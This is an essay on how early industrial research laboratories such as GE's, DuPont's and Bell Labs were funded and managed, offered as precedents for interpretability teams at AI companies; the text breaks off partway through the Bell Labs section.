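# Industrial research laboratories from Bell Labs to Xerox PARC as precedents for interpretability teams in AI companies

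## What industrial laboratories and interpretability teams are, and why a company pays for science

An industrial research laboratory is a unit of a company, separate from its factories and product groups, that employs scientists to do research. Large American companies began to build such laboratories around 1900. The best known are Bell Telephone Laboratories (Bell Labs), which belonged to the American telephone monopoly, and Xerox PARC, a copier manufacturer's research centre in California. Most parent companies, which own and pay for the laboratories, later cut them back or turned them toward near-term needs.

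Frontier AI companies, which train some of the most capable AI models, now pay for research teams in a similar position. Some of these teams work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained AI model and how this produces its behaviour. The work costs money now, and much of its use may be years away. Can a company under commercial pressure keep paying for such research, and what does the record of the earlier laboratories suggest about interpretability teams? Anthropic, a frontier company, says its team has already moved from mapping the mechanisms of models toward applying its methods to real ones, and Google DeepMind's team has made a similar change.

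Doubts about whether companies should pay scientists are older than industrial laboratories. In 1885 T. D. Lockwood headed the patent department at the American Bell Telephone Company, part of the telephone business that later built Bell Labs. He was convinced that it "never will pay commercially, to keep an establishment of professional inventors". *The Changing Structure of American Innovation* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2019) quotes him as typical of the time, when large companies bought patents from independent inventors and used their own technical staff mainly to evaluate them.

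### Basic research, applied research and development

Basic research aims to understand how something works, with no particular product or use chosen in advance. Applied research aims to solve a stated practical problem. Development turns a known result into a working product or process. The US House Science Committee also distinguishes basic from applied research by whether the researchers have a specific application in mind.

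Telephony offers an example of all three. A voice signal fades over distance, so a telephone network needs amplifiers, and for decades these were vacuum tubes. Physicists were doing basic research when they asked why germanium and silicon conduct electricity better when warm, and why they sometimes pass current more easily in one direction than the other. Trying to build an amplifier from such a crystal was applied research. Making the resulting device, the transistor, in large numbers and to a steady quality was development. Development is usually by far the largest of the three. The economist Nelson (1962) reported in *The Link Between Science and Invention* that, around 1960, about 85 per cent of the professional scientists and engineers at Bell Labs worked on specific devices and systems for the telephone network or the military. The other 15 per cent were the research staff of some 500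 people.

In AI, studying how a small network adds numbers on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2, is basic research, since nobody needs the network for its arithmetic. Building a detector that checks a model's internals for signs that a user is asking for help with a weapon is applied research. Getting the detector to run on every conversation without slowing the product down is development.

Basic and applied research overlap more than their definitions suggest. In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"* (2006), the economist Richard Nelson withdrew an assumption he had made in his 1959 article, that basic research goes on with little awareness of practical uses. He had changed his mind after studying the transistor. Much of what scientists call basic research starts from a puzzle about why some technology works, or from a practical problem that has resisted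 solution. The political scientist Donald Stokes called this kind of research "Pasteur's Quadrant", and Nelson placed cancer research, materials science and computer science in it. Interpretability belongs there too. A laboratory in such a field can truthfully describe the same project to its scientists as a search for understanding and to its managers as a step toward a product.

### What interpretability researchers do

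A modern AI model is a neural network, which consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input to produce an output. A large language model has billions of parameters, and nobody writes them by hand. A training program adjusts them little by little until the network does well on its examples. Developers design the training process, but in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms it produces (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2025). The clock-face network, for example, learned a method based on the Fourier transform that roughly treats each number as a position on a circle and each addition as a rotation, whereas a person would count past twelve and start again. Researchers worked out the network's method only after it had been trained.

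Researchers look for such mechanisms by studying the intermediate numbers a network computes as it processes an input. Single neurons, the smallest units of the network, are poor units of analysis because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers instead look for features, patterns of activity that each represent one recognisable thing, and circuits, groups of connected parts that together perform part of the computation. Sharkey and colleagues divide the work into three steps: break the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test the hypothesis. Other researchers begin with a chosen concept, such as deception, and train a simple detector, called a probe, to find where the network represents it. A probe picks up correlations, so it may respond to a signal that the network doesn't use to produce its output.

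A company could use the results to monitor a model for dangerous reasoning, or to catch cases where the reasoning a model writes out differs from what it is actually doing. It could also use them to debug models by finding faults that good test scores can hide. Some image models, for example, learned to recognise fish partly by the fingers of the anglers holding them. A company that understood its models well might also train them better or run them more cheaply, which would directly help its products. Some researchers pursue ambitious interpretability, which means trying to understand a model's mechanisms fully or nearly so by breaking it into understandable parts. Others pursue pragmatic interpretability, choosing work for its use on present safety problems and judging it by measurable tasks. The ambitious approach resembles the research that companies have found hardest to fund.

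### Why companies tend to spend too little

The standard explanation of that difficulty comes from Nelson's 1959 article and Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). Both economists concluded that private companies, left to themselves, would spend less on basic research than would be best for society. That low spending may still be quite rational for the company.

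Nelson's reasoning depended on externalities, as Albuquerque (2008) explains in *Apresentação*, an introduction to a Brazilian reprint of the article. Part of the benefit of basic research is a spillover, which goes to people or firms that did not pay for the research. The share that the paying company can keep is called the appropriability of the result. Nelson also observed that "successful basic research projects very often have practical value in many fields", and *Basic Research Spillovers, Innovation Policy and Growth* builds an economic model on this observation. A company that works in only one of those fields can directly use only a fraction of what it finds, so a company with many lines of business has more reason to pay for basic research.

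Arrow gave three reasons for underinvestment in research. One is risk, which no insurer can sensibly cover, because a company insured against failure would have less reason to succeed. A large corporation can partly insure itself by running many projects, each small relative to its revenue, and this is one reason basic industrial research has been concentrated in large firms. Another is appropriability, the extent to which a company can capture the value of what it discovers. Knowledge leaks when a company uses it and when employees change jobs. It is also hard to sell, because a buyer cannot judge what information is worth until he has it, and by then he has no need to pay. Patents help only in part. In Arrow's example, someone who discovers that a certain metal resists high heat might charge the firms that use it, but could hardly collect from every later inventor whom the discovery prompts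 to test related metals.

Arrow's remaining reason is that knowledge costs no more to produce when a thousand firms use it than when one does. Once the knowledge exists, the best price for society is close to zero, but nobody would pay to produce knowledge that sells at that price. These problems are worst for basic research, because its output is used mainly in further research, where its value is hardest to foresee and to charge for. Arrow concluded that governments or other bodies outside the profit system would have to finance much of it. Nearly four decades later, the National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999) reviewed the theoretical objections to this conclusion and still upheld the general presumption behind it.

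### A break-even calculation

A little arithmetic shows how strongly these forces act. Suppose a company spends an amount C on research now, and the research produces a total benefit B, for everyone, after T years. The company keeps a share s of that benefit. It also discounts the future at a rate r: at 10 per cent, 1.10 dollars next year is worth 1 dollar today, because money in hand could earn that much elsewhere. The company's share is therefore worth sB ÷ (1 + r)ᵀ today, and the research breaks even when this equals C. Rearranging gives the smallest total benefit that justifies the spending:

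B = C × (1 + r)ᵀ ÷ s

If research costs 10 million dollars and pays off in 15 years, the company must receive about 41.8 million dollars to break even at a discount rate of 10 per cent, since 1.1¹⁵ is about 4.18. The total benefit must therefore reach about 52 million dollars if the company keeps 80 per cent of it, or about 209 million if it keeps 20 per cent.

| Total benefit needed to break even on 10 million dollars | Company keeps 80% | Company keeps 20% |
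|---|---|---|
| 15 years, 10% discount rate | 52 million | 209 million |
| 25 years, 10% | 135 million | 542 million |
| 15 years, 15% | 102 million | 407 million |
| 15 years, 5% | 26 million | 104 million |
| 15 years, 10%, one chance in five of success | 261 million | 1,044 million |

Nelson and Arrow worried about research that would benefit society but lose money for the company that funded it. One example is research with a total benefit of 100 million dollars after 15 years. Discounted at 10 per cent a year, that benefit is worth about 24 million today, more than twice the cost of the research, so society gains. But a company that keeps a fifth of the benefit receives less than 5 million at today's value and loses more than half of what it spent. Delay and a higher discount rate do as much damage as spillovers. Waiting ten more years multiplies the benefit needed to justify the research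 by 2.6, and raising the discount rate from 10 to 15 per cent nearly doubles it.

A monopoly keeps more of what its research produces, which moves it from the right-hand column toward the left, and if its income is secure it may also accept a lower discount rate. Arrow accepted that monopoly might raise appropriability, but he found that it also weakens the incentive to invent, because a monopolist already earns high profits and an invention partly replaces them. Suppose buyers take 100 minus p units when the price is p dollars, and an invention cuts the cost of a unit from 60 dollars to 50. In a competitive industry the price is 60 dollars and buyers take 40 units, so an outside inventor can charge a royalty of 10 dollars a unit and earn 400 dollars. A monopolist would sell 20 units at 80 dollars before the invention and 25 units at 75 dollars after it, so its profit would rise from 400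 dollars to 625, a gain of 225. Arrow proved that the monopolist's gain is always smaller under his assumptions, which set aside any difference in appropriability. Whether monopoly favours research therefore depends on which effect is larger, and we can't determine that from theory alone.

The formula also assumes that a manager can put numbers on the delay and the chance of success, which Nelson came to see as a serious weakness. In 2006, he judged that he and Arrow had both been too ready to describe the uncertainty of research with probabilities, when in many cases nobody had imagined the path that events took. Research and finance directors who use such a calculation to argue over a budget are therefore both partly guessing.

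### Why some companies pay anyway

Companies have nonetheless paid for basic research, sometimes for decades. AcaWiki's *Why do firms do basic research (with their own money)?* summarizes a 1990 article in which the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg gives several reasons. Established firms can plan far enough ahead to treat basic research as a very long investment. Much of it also happens by accident, when scientists working on an applied problem make a fundamental discovery, in some cases one that wins a Nobel prize. Taking part in research may be the best way to stay in touch with a scientific community. Good science can also be a sign of competence to government customers.

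Rosenberg also argued that basic research helps a company reach the market first. Añón Higón, in *Corporate Basic Research and First-movers*, tested this on Spanish manufacturers between 2006 and 2011. Firms that continuously did basic research in-house were more likely to introduce products new to the market, in both low- and high-technology industries. The result fits Rosenberg's argument, though firms that can afford steady research may have other advantages that also help them be first.

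A related benefit is absorptive capacity, a company's ability to recognise and use outside research, which it gains partly by doing research itself. The term comes from Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, who drew on psychological research showing that people learn more easily when they already know something related. Students who had learned the programming language Pascal, for example, learned a second language much more effectively than beginners did. Companies are similar. In the 1910s the chemical company DuPont repeatedly failed to make viscose rayon from British patents because, as Arora and colleagues recount, it lacked the scientific staff to understand them. Cohen and Levinthal also concluded that a company that fails to invest in a field early may be unable to build up the ability later, even when the field has become valuable. This risk matters for any decision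 to close a laboratory.

Benefits of this kind arrive early in the break-even calculation and do not depend on the final result. If they are worth 4 million dollars today, the distant payoff has to cover only the remaining 6 million, and the necessary total falls from 52 million to 31 million for the company that keeps 80 per cent, or from 209 million to 125 million for the one that keeps 20. They do not justify unlimited research, however, because a small group may be enough to follow what others publish. Outside science can also replace a corporate laboratory. *A theory of the US innovation ecosystem* (Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi, 2018) presents a model in which universities first supply the scientists who staff corporate laboratories and later supply the start-ups whose inventions make those laboratories less worthwhile, a pattern that fits the decline of corporate research since the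 1980s.

Even research that would repay its cost is hard to manage, because it takes a long time and has few milestones that a non-specialist can judge. Arora and colleagues argue that it therefore survives only with some protection from the business divisions' short-term targets. But a laboratory with too much protection loses touch with the company that funds it.

### Five questions for each laboratory

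Some companies funded their laboratories through a levy, a fixed charge on the whole company's revenue or on its divisions, so no product group controlled the money. Other laboratories had to win contracts from the divisions or from government, and those sponsors could decide for themselves how heavily to discount future returns.

Scientists who choose their own research problems may drift away from the company's business, while product managers tend to choose problems they need solved this year.

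A research team needs an internal customer, a group inside the company that needs its results and can use them. Without one, the company may capture almost none of the benefit, however good the science is.

Knowing who else benefits from a company's research shows how much value spills over to rivals, other industries and the public, and whether anyone outside the company has a reason to help pay for it.

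The arrangement may end because the parent company loses its monopoly, runs short of money or finds a cheaper source of ideas, or because a new chief executive declines to wait 15 years.

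## General Electric and DuPont: early successes with basic research and their limits

General Electric (GE) and DuPont gave other firms their best-known early examples of profitable basic research. Irving Langmuir, a GE chemist, began by studying faults in light bulbs and went on to develop new theory and win a Nobel Prize. Wallace Carothers joined DuPont to study the theory of very large molecules, and his group's work led to nylon. DuPont's managers then spent decades trying to repeat that success.

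### A laboratory to defend the light bulb

In the 1890s GE dominated the American market for Thomas Edison's light bulb, in which a carbon filament glows inside a vacuum. Edison's basic patent expired in 1894, and the bulb was also inefficient. Carbon evaporates quickly above about 2,900 degrees Fahrenheit, and at that temperature it gives off much of its energy as heat instead of light. According to Invention & Technology's *The Man Who Found The Universe In A Light Bulb*, European scientists were developing three better lamps by the end of the decade. Westinghouse, GE's strongest rival, bought the American rights to one of them, a ceramic lamp by the chemist Walther Nernst, and invested in another.

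Charles Steinmetz, GE's leading mathematical engineer, proposed in 1900 that the company respond with a research laboratory. The Edison Tech Center's *General Electric Research Lab History* reports that Edwin Rice, a vice president, argued to GE's management that the laboratory would be expensive but would pay off in the longer term. It opened in Schenectady, New York, on 15 December 1900 (Davies, 2023, *General Electric Opens Research Laboratory*).

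In Arrow's example, an invention was worth only 225 dollars to a monopolist, and no rival could take the market. GE, however, faced that threat from Westinghouse. If a rival gets the cheaper process first and sells at just under 60 dollars, the monopolist's own cost, the monopolist earns nothing. By inventing first it earns 625 dollars, so the invention is worth almost three times as much to it as in Arrow's version. The historian Leonard Reich also treats GE's early research largely as a defence of markets the company already held.

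Willis Whitney, a chemist from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), became the first director. His first laboratory was a barn, which burned down within months. He made little progress in basic research but developed a better carbon filament, which helped GE hold off Westinghouse and won the laboratory some credit with GE's officials. He ran the laboratory partly like a university department. Visiting speakers lectured on radioactivity and electrons, and staff published in scientific journals, though they also had to keep detailed notebooks in case of patent disputes. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Willis Rodney Whitney* (2024), Whitney thought that two men working together were "more powerful than their arithmetical sum", but he also believed that major discoveries depended on exceptional individuals.

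In 1904 European chemists introduced filaments of tantalum and tungsten. Tungsten melts above 6,000 degrees Fahrenheit, so a tungsten filament can run much hotter than a carbon one and turn more electricity into light. GE bought some of the European patent rights, but tungsten crumbled too easily to draw into wire. Whitney brought in William Coolidge, a colleague from MIT, who first made usable but fragile filaments. Coolidge then found that repeated hot working, at gradually falling temperatures, made the metal flexible even when cold. His work was applied research for a product group that was waiting for the result, and GE began to sell bulbs with his ductile tungsten in 1911.

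### Why the bulbs turned black

Langmuir came to Schenectady in the summer of 1909 from a teaching post that left him little time for research. As a student in Germany he had worked under Nernst and studied gases using Nernst's lamp as a small heated vessel. Whitney gave him no project and told him to see whether anything in the laboratory interested him. He chose tungsten filaments, which were still brittle, and suspected that impurities in the metal were the cause.

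If Langmuir was right that impurities made filaments brittle, heating a filament in a vacuum would drive the impurities out as gas. The experiment produced about 7,000 times the filament's volume in gas, far more than the filament could have held. Langmuir traced it to the glass, which held water vapour that drifted into the vacuum and broke apart at the hot metal. This did not solve the brittleness problem, but Whitney was impressed and hired him permanently. Langmuir continued to let different gases into bulbs to study how they behaved at high temperatures, by his own account with no application in mind.

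The new bulbs with ductile filaments soon showed another fault. A dark deposit built up inside the glass and dimmed them severely after a few hundred hours. Other scientists blamed traces of gas left in the bulb, which suggested that GE needed a better vacuum. Langmuir's experiments showed that the deposit was tungsten that had slowly evaporated from the filament and condensed on the glass. Trace gases did not affect the rate, so even a perfect vacuum would not have kept the glass clear.

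Langmuir therefore proposed to fill the bulb with a gas that does not react with tungsten, such as nitrogen. Many of the evaporating atoms would hit gas molecules and bounce back to the filament. But the gas would also carry heat away from the filament, wasting the electricity that tungsten was supposed to save. Langmuir had already studied how heat passes from a hot wire into a gas, the subject of his 1912 paper (National Academy of Sciences, 2024). A thin wire loses more heat to a gas per unit of surface area than a thick one, so he wound the filament into a tight coil, which lost heat more like a single thick rod. The bulb with this coil in nitrogen, and later in argon, became standard for most of the century, and its patents restored GE's hold on the market.

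### From the bulb to surface chemistry

The same experiments led Langmuir to study thin films, a subject with no obvious connection to lighting. According to the Nobel Foundation's page *Irving Langmuir*, when he let hydrogen into a bulb, a layer one atom thick formed on the inside of the glass. He found that chemical reactions also took place in such films on the surface of a hot wire. To learn more, he studied oil on water, which required little more than a large pan.

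A drop of oil on water can spread until it forms a film one molecule thick. Dividing the volume of the drop by the area of the film gives the height of the molecules standing in it. Stearic acid, a fat found in tallow, has molecules about two billionths of a metre long, so a cubic millimetre would cover half a square metre. By 1917 Langmuir had a theory of such films, and in 1932 he won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for his work on surfaces.

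GE found other uses for Langmuir's research. Ernst Alexanderson, a GE engineer, wanted vacuum tubes powerful enough for radio transmitters. Langmuir discovered that electrons leaving a hot filament crowd the space around it and repel those behind them, and he worked out how to design tubes that overcame the effect. Coolidge applied the same findings to X-ray tubes, and by 1913 he had one that was powerful and steady. GE later entered radio and became a leading maker of medical X-ray equipment. This fits Nelson's argument that a company with many lines of business can use more of what it discovers. But Langmuir's theory of how electrons fill shells around an atom mostly benefited chemistry teachers and students, who did not pay GE for it.

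FreakTakes' *Irving Langmuir, the General Electric Research Laboratory* defends a version of a common lesson from this history, that a company should let scientists start from its practical problems and follow them into theory. It concedes that no natural experiment can separate the effect of applied work from the talent of the people who did it. The evidence about Langmuir's motives is also mixed. A recollection in American Heritage says he studied the blackening out of curiosity, without aiming for a better lamp. Science News' *From the November 19, 1932, issue* (1932) likewise called his inventions by-products of pure science. Coolidge set out to fix the filament and succeeded, while Langmuir's work on the same fault did not help. GE benefited from Langmuir's curiosity because he was curious about hot wires and vacuums, and GE made products that depended on them.

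In the 1940s he moved further from the company's business and became interested in making rain by seeding clouds. Invention & Technology credits him with some successes, but a hurricane that had been heading out to sea turned and struck the coast after a seeding, and the work faded under the threat of legal liability. Wise's *Science at General Electric* describes substantial changes after 1945 in who the laboratory's scientists were and how they worked. In interviews for *History of Physicists in Industry* (Anderson and Butler, 2008), physicists recalled that the leading laboratories of the 1950s and 1960s, including GE's, kept research separate from development. Several described scientists tossing results "over the wall" to the rest of the company. Whitney had emphasized that division less, encouraging newcomers to adopt GE's problems as their own.

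### DuPont pays for "pure science"

DuPont began as an explosives manufacturer and expanded into other chemicals, including dyes. In 1920 it paid $4 million for a 60 per cent interest in a French company's rayon business. Most of DuPont's research served products like these. In December 1926 Charles Stine, director of the central Chemical Department, sent the executive committee a memo asking it to fund research that would establish new scientific facts instead of applying known ones.

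According to the American Chemical Society's *Wallace Carothers and the Development of Nylon*, Stine argued that basic research would raise DuPont's prestige, make it easier to recruit chemists with doctorates, and strengthen ties with universities. His fourth and last argument was that something practical might come of it. The first three benefits could begin as soon as the chemists arrived, so his case did not depend on a distant invention.

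The committee approved a slightly modified plan in March 1927. According to Distillations' *Nylon*, the committee gave Stine 25,000 dollars a month, a new laboratory and permission to hire 25 chemists. Joyce (1983), in *Elmer Keiser Bolton*, puts the authorisation at 250,000 dollars, less than the 300,000 that twelve monthly payments would total. Both sums were small for DuPont, which spent 1 million dollars on rayon research in 1934. DuPont's chemists named the new building "Purity Hall". Stine chose five fields: colloids, catalysis, the measurement of basic chemical and physical data, organic synthesis and polymerisation.

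Stine had trouble filling the posts because university scientists doubted that a company would leave them alone. Carothers, an organic chemistry instructor at Harvard, at first hesitated for a similar reason. He accepted after DuPont convinced him that he could work on whatever interested him, with plenty of money for equipment and a staff of young chemists. His salary of $6,000 was nearly double what Harvard paid. He arrived on 6 February 1928. *Wallace Hume Carothers* (Adams, 1939) reproduces a letter he wrote eight days later describing his plan for studying very large molecules.

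### How Carothers built long molecules

A polymer, such as rubber or cellulose, is a material made of many repeated small units. In 1928 chemists still disagreed about what held the units together. Many thought polymers were clumps of small molecules attracted to one another by some unknown force. The German chemist Hermann Staudinger, who studied mainly natural polymers, believed they were long molecules with ordinary chemical bonds. Carothers decided to build polymers himself from small molecules, using reactions that chemists already understood, so he would know what kind of bond joined each unit to the next.

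He started with molecules that had a reactive group at each end. An acid group on one molecule joins to an alcohol group on another and releases water, and the joined molecule still has two free ends, so the chain can keep growing. The arithmetic is simple if the two kinds of group are equal in number. Start with N molecules, whose ends make N matching pairs. Each new bond uses up one pair and reduces the number of separate molecules by one. When a fraction p of the pairs has reacted, N(1 − p) molecules remain, and each contains on average

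N ÷ N(1 − p) = 1 ÷ (1 − p) of the original units.

Chemists call this the Carothers equation. If 95 per cent of the pairs react, the average chain has 20 units. At 99 per cent it has 100, and at 99.5 per cent it has 200. Long chains therefore need a reaction that is very nearly complete.

Carothers's early polyesters did not exceed a molecular weight of about 4,000, and he concluded that the water released by the reaction was stopping their growth. His group then used a molecular still, a vessel in which a strong vacuum and a cold surface close to the hot material removed the water as it formed. In April 1930 his associate Julian Hill used one to make a polyester with a molecular weight of about 12,000. By the Carothers equation, making the chains three times as long required leaving only a third as many ends unreacted.

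Hill touched the molten polyester with a rod and pulled out a long thread. Once the thread had cooled, he could stretch it to several times its length, which made it strong and elastic. The group had been testing a theory about molecules and had accidentally found a way to make fibres. But the polyester fibres melted too easily for laundering and ironing, and in late 1932 the chemists stopped looking for a better fibre.

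### Neoprene, nylon and a new director

By then Elmer Bolton headed the Chemical Department. He had directed research on dyes before returning to the department in 1929 as Stine's deputy, and he took over in 1930 after Stine moved up to the executive committee. Stine had emphasised pure science, but Bolton thought research should aim at clearly defined applications, and he already had one in mind.

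Bolton had followed German attempts to make synthetic rubber as a young researcher in Berlin. His staff at DuPont began work on it in September 1925, and the following year they hired Julius Nieuwland, a priest and chemist at Notre Dame, as a consultant on compounds made from acetylene. After three years they had made little progress toward a rubber, so Bolton asked Carothers's group to study these compounds. In March 1930 Arnold Collins, while purifying one of them, set aside a little of an unknown liquid. Within days the liquid had turned into a solid that bounced.

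Chemists from the dye department had a pilot plant running nineteen months after development began, and it could make 1,500 pounds a month. DuPont announced the material, later called neoprene, in November 1931. It initially cost twenty times as much as natural rubber, but it resisted oil and weather so well that DuPont found profitable uses for it. Fundamental research contributed a skilled group and an accidental discovery, but Bolton had been pursuing synthetic rubber since before DuPont hired Carothers.

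In early 1934 Bolton also urged Carothers to look again for a fibre that DuPont could sell, and Carothers turned from polyesters to polyamides, which have nitrogen in the links between their units. In May Donald Coffman, a member of the group, pulled an elastic fibre that lacked the polyesters' faults. But its starting material was very hard to make, so the group kept looking. By 1935 there were two main candidates, which the chemists named 5,10 and 6,6 after the number of carbon atoms in their ingredients.

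Carothers preferred 5,10, but Bolton chose 6,6 because one ingredient of 5,10 came from castor oil, and he thought a major industry could not depend on such a source. DuPont could make both ingredients of 6,6 from benzene, which was plentiful. Carothers's group first made 6,6 on 28 February 1935. It melted at 263 degrees Celsius, well above the temperature of an iron, and DuPont selected it for production that July.

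Carothers lost some of his freedom under Bolton, his director. He continued to do theoretical work and published 31 papers on polymers, but Bolton now proposed important projects and overruled him on the choice of fibre. Without those interventions, DuPont might have had an excellent theory of polymers but no nylon. Adams quotes a tribute in which Bolton wrote that Carothers had worked on problems "of his own selection", and Joyce describes Bolton as giving him full support. These accounts may be partial, because Joyce had worked under Bolton, and Adams was Bolton's friend, a DuPont consultant and Carothers's former teacher.

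Carothers, who had long suffered from depression, took his own life in April 1937. By the time DuPont began building a nylon plant at Seaford, Delaware, in 1938, more than 230 chemists and engineers had worked on the fibre at a cost of $27 million, according to the American Chemical Society. The plant cost another $8 million, a sixth of DuPont's net earnings that year. Production started in December 1939, and nylon stockings went on sale nationwide on 15 May 1940. DuPont sold $9 million of nylon in 1940 and $25 million in 1941.

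Research was a small part of this bill. If DuPont had spent 300,000 dollars on Stine's programme every year from 1927 to 1938, its five fields would have cost a total of 3.6 million dollars, or about 6.4 million with interest at 10 per cent. Most of the bill went on problems such as pumping molten nylon at 4,000 pounds per square inch and finding a coating that did not gum up knitting machines. DuPont also had a rayon business, and its experience of producing fibres helped it to commercialise nylon, according to SCI's *Changing face of innovation in the US chemical industry* (2016).

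### The search for new nylons

*Science and Corporate Strategy* (1988), by David Hounshell and John Kenly Smith, covers DuPont's research from 1902 to 1980. Reynolds, in *Where Science, Technology, And Profit Motive Meet*, welcomed it as the first detailed scholarly study of its kind. The book describes how DuPont's executives took nylon as proof that fundamental research could create large new businesses. After 1945 the company expanded research in the hope of finding "new nylons". SCI calls this idea "The DuPont Model": hire smart chemists, support them well, and they will invent materials that succeed commercially. The model promises much more than Stine did in 1926, and it omits Bolton's role.

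DuPont also could not tell from one success whether it had found a reliable method or been lucky. Suppose that each of Stine's five fields had a one-in-fifty chance of producing a success as large as nylon. The chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.98⁵, or nearly 10 per cent. If ten companies had run the same programme, at least one would probably have had a success that large and concluded that the method worked.

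Carothers had also entered polymer science at an unusually good time. In 1928 chemists still disagreed about what polymers were, so a general theory opened up a range of new materials at once. After the war DuPont's chemists worked in a field he had helped make familiar, and their competitors could read his papers. His group had given up on polyester in 1932, for example, but British chemists who built on his work later found a version that melted at a high enough temperature. DuPont had to buy the American rights before it could sell the fibre as Dacron.

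The technical staff of DuPont's Chemical Department grew from 121 in 1930 to 203 in 1951, and the company put up new brick buildings around a grassy mall at its Experimental Station in 1948 and 1949, according to SAH Archipedia. In the 1960s, when many companies looked to Bell Labs as their model, DuPont published more in the American Chemical Society's journals than MIT and Caltech combined (Southwood, *Whatever happened to the industrial R&D lab?*).

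The research produced useful products. Joyce lists weedkillers that DuPont first sold in 1953 and 1954, a weather-resistant plastic film that reached the market in 1961, and a plastic printing plate that took ten years to develop. Kevlar, a very strong fibre, followed in the 1970s (DuPont, 2013). But none of these changed the company as nylon had. Some expensive projects failed outright. DuPont launched Corfam, a synthetic leather for shoes, in the 1960s and withdrew it in 1971 after losing about 100 million dollars, several times nylon's development cost before adjusting for inflation.

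DuPont also found it harder to keep the benefits of its research. In 1951 it licensed nylon to other producers, partly to meet demand and partly to avoid an antitrust suit, according to Distillations. More rivals now employed polymer chemists, who could develop competing materials before DuPont recovered its costs. In the break-even calculation, DuPont's share of the benefit was falling while the cost of each new product rose.

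Opinion among research managers was also changing. Anderson and Butler quote a 1950 book on industrial research that left the choice of problems to "the man who is doing the research". By the mid-1960s, a major study of American research warned that this approach could put scientists' interests ahead of the company's technical needs. DuPont's executives had reason to agree, since years of research spending had not produced another nylon. In the 1970s, as oil prices rose and earnings came under pressure, they shifted more of the company's research to improving existing products.

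DuPont nonetheless kept a central research department for decades more. The company was shrinking by 2003, when staff celebrated the Experimental Station's centenary. In 2016, ninety years after Stine's memo and as a merger with Dow Chemical approached, DuPont eliminated the department as a separate unit in a reorganisation. Arora and colleagues describe this as the closure of DuPont's central laboratory.

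## Bell Labs under the telephone monopoly, 1925 to 1984

Bell Labs belonged to a company that ran most of the American telephone network, made the equipment for it and could recover research costs through customers' bills, whereas DuPont had to find buyers for every new material its chemists invented. With that support, Bell Labs staff invented the transistor and the solar cell, developed the idea of the cellular telephone network and did some of the most admired basic research of the century. *What the Legendary Bell Labs Can Teach Us About Innovation* (Gertner, 2026) counts about 30,000 patents and 11 Nobel Prizes. Companies that took Bell Labs as their model could not copy its parent company's telephone monopoly.

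### One owner for the network, the factories and the laboratory

The American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T) headed the Bell System, a group of companies. Operating companies such as New York Telephone provided local service, and AT&T's Long Lines division carried calls between them. Western Electric, a manufacturing subsidiary, made the telephones, switches and transmission equipment. AT&T and Western Electric jointly owned Bell Labs, which did research and development for the whole system and for the military. *Memories* (Noll, 2015) describes this arrangement from Noll's years at the laboratory in the 1960s. In 1979 the California state regulator counted 23 operating companies, which served all or part of every state except Hawaii and Alaska (CPUC, 1979).

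The operating companies bought their equipment from Western Electric, giving the manufacturer more than 90 per cent of the American market. In 1956 AT&T owned or controlled 98 per cent of the country's long-distance facilities and 85 per cent of its local ones (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017, *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*). AT&T could therefore take a better cable from the laboratory to the factory and into the network without having to persuade an outside buyer.

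When Bell Labs opened on 1 January 1925, nobody knew which sciences would matter for telephony. Harold Arnold, its first director of research, listed physiology, psychology and meteorology among his department's fields, along with metallurgy, optics and mathematics. Nelson's argument that a broad business can use more of its discoveries applies here, but a federal investigation in 1934 found that the Bell System was using the inventions in only 4,225 of the 9,255 patents it owned or controlled.

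### How telephone bills paid for research

Telephone customers' bills helped fund research at Bell Labs. Under the license contract, each operating company paid AT&T a share of its revenue. In return, according to Judge Mercure's summary of the agreements, the companies received rights to AT&T's patents and the benefit of Bell Labs' research and systems engineering. Arno Penzias, the laboratory's vice president for research, told a 1984 seminar that 2.5 per cent of all telephone bills had gone to AT&T for central services, and that part of this money had funded research (MIT Research Program on Communications Policy, *Research at Bell*, 1984).

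State regulators approved the levy that funded research, according to the National Research Council's *Renewing U.S. Telecommunications Research* (2006). Regulators allowed a telephone company to charge enough to cover its accepted costs and earn a reasonable return on its investment, so once they accepted research as a cost, customers paid for it along with the poles and wires. Western Electric paid for most of the development of specific products, which it could recover in the price of its equipment.

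In the mid-1960s, by Noll's figures, the Bell System spent about 2.8 per cent of its revenue on research and development, but only about 0.3 per cent on research alone. The formal research area employed about 6 per cent of Bell Labs' staff, but research took about 12 per cent of the budget, partly because the advanced development departments also did some research. Nelson's figure of 15 per cent for research staff is higher because he counted only professional scientists and engineers.

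Because the levy was a share of revenue, the money grew with the telephone business, and so did the laboratory. Watzinger and colleagues give these figures:

| Year | Operating revenue (billion dollars) | Bell Labs staff |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 3.2 | 6,000 |
| 1955 | 5.3 | 10,000 |
| 1960 | 7.3 | 12,000 |
| 1965 | 11 | 15,000 |

At Noll's percentages, the 1965 revenue would have supported about $310 million of research and development, including $33 million of research. Gertner reports that Bell Labs still had about 15,000 people in the late 1960s, and that by the early 1980s it had about 25,000 and an annual budget of $2 billion. Most of this growth was in development. The number of researchers rose only from about 1,000 in 1960 to 1,200 in 1981.

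The company in the break-even calculation waits 15 years to recover its money. AT&T's customers paid for research soon after AT&T incurred the cost, so AT&T did not have to recover it from the results. Regulation also limited what AT&T could gain, since a cheaper network would eventually lead to lower telephone charges. The arrangement suited long and uncertain research unusually well, as long as AT&T kept its monopoly and regulators kept letting it charge customers for the research.

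### Kelly's organisation

Mervin Kelly did more than anyone else to shape how Bell Labs worked. He was a physicist who had spent years on vacuum tubes, and his group had raised the life of the network's amplifier tubes from 1,000 hours to 80,000. He became director of research in 1936 and president in 1951. AT&T did not fund everything he wanted. Pierce (1975), an engineer who worked under Kelly, writes in the memoir *Mervin Joe Kelly* that Kelly twice offered AT&T's president his resignation because important work lacked money, and got the money both times.

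In 1950 Kelly described the organisation in a lecture to the Royal Society in London. He thought even well-informed people noticed research and mass production but overlooked the long series of steps between them. He called the whole series "organized creative technology" and divided the part before manufacture into three areas.

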